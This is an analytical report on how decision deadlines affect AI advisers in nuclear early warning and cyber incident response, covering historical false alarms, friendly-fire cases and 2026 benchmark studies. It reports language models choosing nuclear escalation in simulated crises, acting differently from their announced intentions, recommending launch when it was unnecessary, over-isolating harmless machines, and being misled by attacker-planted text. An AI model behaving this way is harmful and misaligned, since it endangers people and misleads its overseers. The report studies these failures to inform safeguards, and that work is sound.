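In the best-known false alarms of nuclear attack, people found the error by checking other sensors, waiting for more data or noticing something implausible. Reasoning longer about the original warning would usually have helped very little.

### From launch to decision

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Satellites can detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, but ground radars detect it only once it rises above their horizon. In 1959, NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command for air and missile warning, began developing radars to detect missiles. According to *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, engineers designed them to give 15 to 25 minutes' warning of an attack over the North Pole. For a 30-minute flight, radar can therefore confirm a satellite's report 5 to 15 minutes after launch.

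Officers have to assess the warning data and brief the president, and missile crews have to receive and carry out any order before enemy warheads destroy their missiles. According to a Congressional Research Service primer on nuclear command, that leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide.

A missile from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon. William Odom, who worked for President Carter's national security adviser, took the call and said it made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

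These deadlines apply if a country wants to be able to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have only minutes in that case, but days or weeks in others.

### A graded answer in about three minutes

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011 and later released a censored copy. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, sets out the three steps it requires:

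1. Detection: tell a launch or a nuclear explosion apart from known satellites and background noise, such as solar glare.
2. Discrimination: work out from the missile's direction and other features whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies.
3. Notification: send command centres the facts they need for a decision, including what happened, where and when.

Operators can adjust how often the system gives false alarms but, according to the instruction, can never eliminate them. They therefore look for confirmation from both infrared satellites and radar, which are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

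Lieutenant-General Pierre St-Amand of NORAD told Canadian MPs that officers share news of a missile launch with Canada before they determine whether it is an attack or something else, such as a research launch (transcript on openparliament.ca).

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, wrote that NORAD's officers had about three minutes to give a first assessment. They had to report how confident they were that North America was under attack, from no confidence to high confidence. Strategic Command blacked out the performance measures in its instruction, so Blair's figure is hard to check against them.

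This assessment is a partial answer. Officers have to give it when time is up, even if the radars could not yet have detected the missile, and they can revise it as data arrive. An AI adviser could do the same and also report what evidence is missing and when it should arrive. For example, "Low confidence, radar data due in four minutes" would be more useful to a commander than "low confidence" alone.

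The US system also links its response to the strength of the warning. Officers can hold a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference, and finally a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. Early in this process, the military can take reversible steps, such as having bomber crews start their engines. Decision theory favours such steps while the answer is uncertain, but an adversary who sees bombers preparing for take-off may not know that this is a precaution.

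For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, the same instruction sets the opposite priority. Hayes explains that commanders accept more false reports to get a faster warning, a policy known as "assured" warning. This makes sense if the warning only sends soldiers to shelter, because an unnecessary trip does little harm. The two systems share satellites but balance speed against accuracy differently, and an AI adviser would likewise need different settings for different actions.

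Some checks are weaker in a crisis. In peacetime, an operator in the system for short-range missiles has to take two separate actions to release a warning message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The change saves very little time and removes a safeguard just when operators are most likely to expect an attack.

### Test data, a faulty chip and a real launch

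On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Someone had mistakenly loaded a test disk into NORAD's live system, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* explains. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed, according to a memorandum to President Carter published by the National Security Archive.

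Officers resolved the alarm by contacting the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD recognised the error in three minutes, while the National Security Archive says NORAD took eight to reach its conclusion. The two figures may refer to different steps.

Checking where the data on the screens came from would have been more useful than analyzing them for longer, which would probably not have helped and might have done harm. The test simulated a realistic attack, so an adviser that studied only those data could have become more confident that the attack was real.

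The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognise as false from the screens. The displayed number of incoming missiles went from 2 to 0 to 200, and the inconsistency alerted operators to a problem, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents. The sensors had again detected no attack. NORAD's computer regularly sent test messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

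Software could have caught this error almost immediately by comparing each count with the previous one or with the sensor data. More time to reason would have added little. An organisation that wants protection against faults like this should build in such quick checks, whatever else its adviser does.

The fault returned three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the computers generated almost the same information as on 3 June. Some bomber crews started their engines, but this time officers did not call a threat assessment conference. They had probably learned from the earlier alarm, which saved time, but it would also have made it easier for them to dismiss a real attack that looked like the fault.

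Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter he considered the situation "very serious". He advised the president to expect another false alert but thought "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, according to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive. Launches there were not unusual, but the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. They ended the conference five minutes later because both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

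Waiting for evidence was the right response in this case because the first tracking data fitted both a test and an attack, and only the missile's later path could show which it was.

### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Most of what is publicly known about his decision comes from interviews he gave years later, so the details are less certain than those of the American cases.

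Petrov said he doubted the warning because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

The system had rated the reliability of its warning as "highest", which illustrates the danger of an adviser with poorly calibrated confidence. Petrov was unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He still reported it as false, which was reasonable if a mistaken report of an attack would do much more harm than a mistaken denial.

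More analysis of the satellite images would have helped only if it could tell sunlight from a rocket engine, and the software evidently could not. General knowledge about how a nuclear war might start was more useful. A modern language model has this knowledge and could apply it in seconds. But seeing only five missiles did not prove that the alarm was false, since a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

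In all these cases, the people who distrusted a warning were right. The sample is one-sided, because officers have never had to recognise a real nuclear attack. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, which makes distrust a good habit on average. The record can't show how often the same habit would lead officers to dismiss a true warning.

### Crews with about a minute to fire

Crews who defend ships and bases against missiles face the same problem with less time and fewer people to consult. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the jet had not responded to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

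The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting briefly for new data might therefore have saved the aircraft, while thinking longer about the existing classification might only have confirmed it.

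On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 jet and killed its pilot. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. The operators had the authority to stop an engagement, but they had little time or reason to question the computer.

In a similar accident in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the same group of ships, who noticed that a contact the cruiser had treated as an incoming missile appeared as a friendly aircraft. Information that could have prevented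 the accident was available nearby but did not reach the crew in time.

An adviser for these crews would need to find such contradictions in a few seconds. If two systems identify a contact differently, it could report the discrepancy at once instead of trying to work out which is right. The crew would still face a hard choice, because holding fire could let a real missile hit the ship.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

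A longer window doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the advice. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

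Armed US personnel were planning to board a ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called off the operation after they determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the AFP account in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest.

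CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, and AFP reported no immediate response from US Central Command. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with finding the mistake, while AFP refers only to officials.

People clearly had more time to decide than in a missile alert, enough to circulate a report, plan a boarding and launch aircraft. Someone could have checked the manifest or asked another analyst before the report went out. The public accounts don't establish whether more reasoning would have led the chatbot to identify the cargo correctly. If the manifest was vague, the chatbot needed more evidence, and its best answer would have been that it could not identify the cargo.

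The error also became harder to see as the report moved up. An analyst who asks a chatbot a question can see the answer's wording and which documents it relied on, but a commander who receives the finished intelligence report may not know that a chatbot was involved. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, had warned of this problem a year earlier. He proposed that leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, a rule that would have been useful here too.

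### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline might change what an AI adviser recommends as well as how accurate it is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

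Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline in the story. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of open-ended games. Its side twice ended up in full nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that a random accident escalated. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war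 deliberately.

None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

These deadlines limited the number of turns, but the models could reason as usual on each one, so the experiment provides no evidence about fast mode or smaller reasoning budgets. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully isolated, because they were part of different stories with different stakes. The win rates are also uncertain because there were so few games, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

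The game's rules may explain part of the change. With a deadline, a player who is behind on the last turn loses for good, so it has a reason to gamble. A warning officer's job is to say whether an attack is real, and escalating doesn't help with that, so the experiment is more relevant to an adviser that recommends military responses. Carlon and colleagues found that a stated token limit hardly changed how long a model reasoned, but Payne's results suggest that a deadline in the scenario could still change its advice. Developers should test such an adviser on the same crisis with and without a deadline.

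More deliberation does not necessarily make a model more cautious either. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. In one version, the country was certain to win without a launch, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of 30 runs when the prompt was in English.

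Touchent then added an instruction to think, reason and write out all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. In the original English runs, the model launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning included moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

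Touchent deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt and told the model that its leaders expected to win. Touchent also kept the models at a low reasoning setting and did not vary how long they thought, so the experiment shows that how a model reasons can affect its decision, but not whether thinking longer does. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version, regardless of language. An organisation that gives its adviser more time in the hope of more restraint would need to test whether the extra time has that effect.

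### Whether AI would give leaders more time

The case for using AI in missile warning is that it can sort data faster, which leaves people more time to decide. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault.

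The second kind of check would have been more useful in the historical cases. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults inside the warning system, and an AI that checked whether the sensors supported the display could have found them quickly. A program that checked only whether the displayed missiles looked real might have failed in 1979, because the test data were realistic.

Defence researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command offers both opportunities and risks. In their 2026 reassessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, they write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continue, for example in cybersecurity.

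Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide only if they use the time saved to deliberate. If they have ten minutes and AI cuts the analysis from four minutes to one, they have nine minutes to decide instead of six. But a government could also use the gain to launch three minutes sooner, or to adopt a plan that depends on a faster decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports a similar fear from two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A forecast by a rival's researchers is not evidence of an American plan, but if Chinese leaders believe it, they may feel pressure to decide faster too.

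Shanahan worries more about false confidence. He argues that errors could spread from one AI system to another, and that people trust machines too much under stress and time pressure. AI could also influence a nuclear decision through intelligence reports or conventional sensors outside the nuclear system, without leaders knowing. In a crisis, leaders may have no time to ask how AI shaped the advice. He therefore wants governments to study these effects beforehand, though he accepts that AI could improve early warning in some cases.

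People may also lose the habit of checking. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton researchers who found that people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. It also quotes a warning that AI could discourage experienced analysts from following the "gut feeling" that helps them identify rare exceptions. Petrov described his own decision in similar terms. But intuition is also a common source of error, so an organisation would want to know how often its analysts are right when they overrule the machine.

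A third group would give leaders more time to decide. If a country no longer planned to launch on warning, its leaders could wait for radar, a second assessment or even the first explosions before they decided. They would not need a faster adviser, and they would have time to discover a false alarm. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

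Critics of this approach reply that an enemy might be tempted to strike first if it expected to destroy missiles in their silos. They also fear that countries would race to restore their readiness in a crisis. Their argument is much weaker for a country whose submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. But Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, countries would be less sure they could retaliate. They would then have more reason to launch early.

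### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

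In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but the agreement is not binding and includes no way to verify compliance. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia voted against it.

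The agreement between Biden and Xi covers who decides but not how that person receives advice. A president who has six minutes and relies on an AI summary would still be in control under its terms, even if there was no time to question the summary. The American promise is broader because it also covers the actions that inform the decision. To keep that promise, the military would have to give officers the means and time to check an AI's assessment against the sensor data before the assessment reaches the president.

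## Evidence from cyber incident response

Security teams can undo many of their emergency actions. They can cut a computer off from the network in seconds and reconnect it if the alarm was false, so they don't always have to wait for an adviser to finish reasoning.

### From alert to recovery

A defender's work usually has five stages:

1. Alert: monitoring software flags something unusual, such as a login from an unfamiliar country.
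2. Triage: an analyst or a program decides whether to close the alert or escalate it for a closer look.
3. Investigation: analysts search the logs to work out what the intruder did and which machines the intruder reached.
4. Containment: the team stops the intruder from getting further, for example by isolating a machine, blocking a web address or resetting a password.
5. Recovery: the team removes whatever the intruder left behind and restores its systems, often from backups.

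According to *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a typical security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people judging network alerts without AI help took an average of 187 seconds per alert. At that speed, judging 10,000 alerts a day would take about 65 people working eight-hour shifts. Many teams are far smaller. The centre at a large university described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) had two full-time analysts and 10 to 20 students who each worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

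When there are too many alerts to handle, triage is the riskiest stage to rush. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so one wrong dismissal can let an attack continue unnoticed.

### How long defenders have

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to another, an interval it calls the breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. The company says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figures come from intrusions that the company's analysts observed, and they exclude intruders who never got past the first machine.

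Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* is also a vendor report, from Google's incident response business, Mandiant. It measures how quickly some criminals who specialise in breaking in hand over their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the handover needs no separate step. The median doesn't measure how soon the second group did any damage.

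Mandiant's figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations, according to SecurityWeek's article on *M-Trends 2026*. The sample therefore covers organisations that brought in Mandiant, and probably few of the small incidents that companies handle themselves. It includes slow intrusions as well as fast ones. Intruders' median time on a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers, according to Google Cloud.

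No analyst could reliably investigate and decide within 27 seconds. Participants in *ContextBuddy* needed 142 seconds per alert even with AI help. Tsegai and colleagues built an AI triage system that takes an average of 12.7 seconds per alert. If the alert appeared at the moment of the break-in, that would leave a person about 14 seconds to read the system's answer, decide and act.

In the average case, 29 minutes is enough for one alert but may not be enough for a queue. One analyst would finish the tenth alert in line after about 31 minutes at the unaided speed and 24 minutes at the aided speed. Queue delays can therefore matter more than the adviser's reasoning time.

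*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a research proposal on automating security work, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for review, nobody can approve each action, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether software may act without approval or should not act.

### Isolate first or investigate first

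The same proposal treats reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because a mistake that can be undone does less lasting harm. A security team can reconnect a machine it isolated by mistake, whereas a commander cannot recall a missile after launch and a triage nurse cannot undo an hour's delay in a patient's treatment. The security team can also leave the isolated machine running, so that analysts can examine it while the adviser reasons for several more minutes.

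Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder has reached a company's order-processing server, and investigating would take 20 minutes. If the alert is false, isolating the server during the investigation loses $20,000 of business. If it is real, isolating the server immediately rather than after the investigation saves an average of $180,000, net of the lost business. The table uses these invented figures to show the avoidable cost of each choice.

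| | Real intruder | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate now, then investigate | $0 | $20,000 |
| Investigate first | $180,000 | $0 |

The team can find its threshold in the same way as the clinician who was deciding whether to treat a patient. If *p* is the probability of a real intruder, the two choices are equally good when

*p* = cost of needless isolation / (cost of needless isolation + avoided loss) = 20,000 / 200,000 = 10%.

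*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) derives the same formula for decisions about donor kidneys. At a probability of 30%, the expected cost is $14,000 for isolating now (70% of $20,000) and $54,000 for investigating first (30% of $180,000). At 5%, the expected costs are $19,000 and $9,000, so the team should investigate first.

Each kind of machine needs its own probability threshold for isolation. If needlessly isolating an employee's laptop costs $200 and prompt isolation would avoid a loss of $20,000, the threshold is about 1%. With a threshold that low, most isolations will be needless even if the adviser is perfectly calibrated, and staff may lose patience with the adviser.

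An adviser that puts the probability for the server at 30% after five seconds should immediately recommend isolation and keep reasoning, because its later answer can help the team decide when to reconnect it. If its first estimate is 8%, a few more seconds of reasoning may be worthwhile before it recommends anything, because a small change would take the estimate over the threshold.

If lost business and expected damage both grow steadily with time, the threshold stays at 10% however long the investigation takes. But if each isolation also costs $10,000 for restarting the service, the threshold is 14% for a 20-minute investigation and 25% for a five-minute one. With this fixed cost, the faster the adviser can investigate, the more often the team should let it finish before isolating anything.

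Isolation may also fail. *SENTINEL-RL* warns that it is risky to guess whether isolating a machine will cut off the intruder or only drive them to another machine. If isolation worked half the time, the avoided loss in the example would fall to $90,000 and the threshold would rise to 18%.

### Whether models isolate the right machines

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models, on 40 simulated incidents each, as defenders against an attacker who keeps advancing. A model can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate machines, block web domains and reset users' accounts. The simulation limits it to 15 steps but does not convert steps into seconds.

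| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

The models always identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Barnes concludes that they lack restraint. Claude waited longest and made wrong containments in the fewest incidents, mostly because it often contained nothing. When it did act, it made a wrong containment in 72% of incidents, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek. Waiting six steps longer than GPT-5.2 therefore improved Claude's result only modestly.

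Whether the models acted too readily also depends on how much harm wrong and missed containments do. The models made about 0.43 wrong containments for each correct one, so roughly 70% of their containments were right. Given the losses in the server example, a containment that is 70% likely to be right is well worth making. Barnes's scoring penalises wrong containments but not missed ones, so it can't show which model would have kept total damage lowest.

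The models consulted trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of their containments, so a quick lookup might have prevented some errors without much delay.

The incidents also contained text the attacker had planted to mislead the defender. The most effective kind influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of incidents. An intruder who can trigger needless isolations can use the defender's own software to do damage, so a threshold based on ordinary false alarms will be too low.

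### Whether longer reasoning improves an investigation

The strongest evidence for longer reasoning comes from *ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Microsoft. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and wrote 589 test questions about them. A model must search 57 tables of logs to find each answer, and it gets partial credit for useful intermediate findings. GPT-5 scored 56.2% at high reasoning and 37.5% at low, according to SC Media. The drop is nearly 19 percentage points, or a third of the higher score, although Microsoft (2025), which sells security software, wrongly describes it as nearly 19%.

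Scores also rose sharply as the limit on a model's turns searching the database went from 5 to 15, then levelled off. The best model in the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 60.6%.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that extra effort barely improved models' answers to 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. GPT-5.5 earned 81.0% of the available points at its default effort and 81.4% at high effort. Doubling the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with fewer than half as many tool calls as GPT-5.5. Choosing the right searches seems to have mattered more than doing many searches.

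The two results may be compatible. GPT-5's effort rose from low to high, while GPT-5.5's rose from its default, so most of the benefit may come from the first part of the reasoning. Kassianik and colleagues also used a public exercise from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. More reasoning would add little to an answer the model had memorized.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, tested models on 609 multiple-choice questions about malicious software and 588 about reports on attackers. An answer counted only if the model chose every correct option and no wrong one. Models got 23–34% of the first set right and 43–53% of the second. Reasoning models did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 comparison because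 it compares different models rather than one model at different settings.

A model can also answer most questions correctly without understanding the whole incident. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 incidents, with several questions about each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident correctly, but got every question right in only eight incidents. An early mistake often led to wrong answers on later questions that depended on it. A team that misses one of the machines an intruder reached may have to start containment again.

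Tsegai and colleagues studied the first decision in incident response, whether to dismiss an alert. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The simplest method, which allowed up to three searches before an answer, missed 40.4% of the attacks. Four other methods were more elaborate and used more computation, but did worse overall. When the model reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79. A second kind of self-review corrected 25 and introduced 132.

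The model often treated an unsuccessful search as a sign that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned any.

The researchers' own system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One model gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of attacks. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the first model alone used less than a fifth of the tokens that the whole system used. It performed almost as well, and the difference in performance could be due to chance. A team with little time could therefore start with the first model's answer.

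These results probably overstate the system's performance, because the attacks were easy to separate from normal activity. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) and none of the harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught nearly all the attacks with no false alarms and almost no delay. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, the system still caught 95%, but that sample contained only about 20 attack alerts.

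*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often reported harmless activity as an attack. It tested five models on logs from 51 attacks and harmless situations, and larger models were not always better than smaller ones. Condensing the logs beforehand improved some models' performance on every task. In one case, this reduced 1.2 million lines to about 5,200, which would also leave much less to read when time is short.

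### Analysts working with AI

In *ContextBuddy*, an assistant that pointed out the relevant features of an alert raised people's accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut their time from 187 seconds to 142. The share of people who recognised the false alarms rose from zero to 53.8%. But the study appears to have had only about 13 participants, judging by the percentages. A second version of the assistant did not improve accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to participants using it last. Practice or fatigue may also have affected the other results.

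A larger trial suggests a danger in showing people the AI's verdict. Bono (2025), of Microsoft, reports in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* on 167 security analysts who each judged 25 suspicious emails. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, and a control group did not. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so the researchers added some deliberately.

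| Planted mistake | Missed with the agent | Missed without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious email that the agent cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the agent flagged | 54% | 48% |

The first difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be. Analysts with the agent spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) So the analysts with the agent were not simply rushing when they missed far more of the attacks that it had cleared.

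Bono concludes that analysts should review only the emails the agent flags. On the original emails, they would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. But nobody would catch the attacks the agent missed. Suppose 5 of every 100 cleared emails are malicious, the rate the researchers told participants to expect. At the trial's rates, analysts who read all 100 would spend about three hours, catch 2.7 of the 5 attacks and raise about 13 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed email can do. A team could also have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since the control group caught 83% of the same attacks.

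### Wrong containment and human approval

*SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software wrongly isolates a critical server. The software detects that the server is renaming large numbers of files, which can be a sign of ransomware. But the activity is an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. Reasoning for much longer would not have revealed the migration, because nobody had given the software the schedule of approved changes.

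Security software has caused far larger disruptions. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. *SecODD* cites this as evidence that defensive tools can bring down the services they protect, though the update was not a mistaken containment.

The proposed safeguards would withdraw the software's authority to act when information about approved changes is missing, and require two independent signs of ransomware before isolation. If the probability of an attack is 10%, a second sign that is ten times as likely in an attack as in normal activity raises it to 53%. But waiting for that sign may give real ransomware time to spread, so the two-sign rule suits critical servers better than laptops.

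*Agentic SABRE* (2026) proposes automatic containment only when the estimated risk is very high and the uncertainty is low, with less clear cases going to a person. This protects services from needless isolation, but given the costs in the server example, it would delay many isolations that are worth making at a probability of 30%. The rule would work better if its thresholds depended on what each isolation costs.

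Official guidance largely leaves organisations to decide when software may contain an attack without a person's approval. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives examples of both automatic containment by software and containment chosen by responders. It doesn't set a confidence threshold or require a person to approve every action. An organisation can therefore let software isolate laptops immediately, but require the duty analyst's approval to isolate an important server and a manager's approval to erase a machine.

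## How advisers could be trained and tested for honest early answers

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that stay the same while the model works, and they reward only the final answer. A model can then earn full marks for an answer that would come too late in an emergency, or for a lucky guess stated with complete confidence. Researchers have started to change both the training conditions and the rewards. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

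### Practice in a world that keeps moving

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two simple games. In Frogger, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a snake towards food and away from obstacles. The games advance each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. The researchers call their method real-time reasoning training, and it has three parts:

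1. Real-time practice: the model trains in the moving game. If it is still reasoning when the game advances, it makes no move, and a car may hit it.
2. New observations during reasoning: each time the game advances, software adds the new position to the text the model is working on. Otherwise the model would see it only after its next move, and might plan around a car that was no longer there.
3. Rising time pressure: training starts with 1,600 tokens between updates, and the researchers shorten this interval after every 40 of the 640 training steps. To get down to 50 tokens, they cut it by about a fifth each time.

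The table shows the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake as each part was added. The new task was a version of the game that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
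| Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

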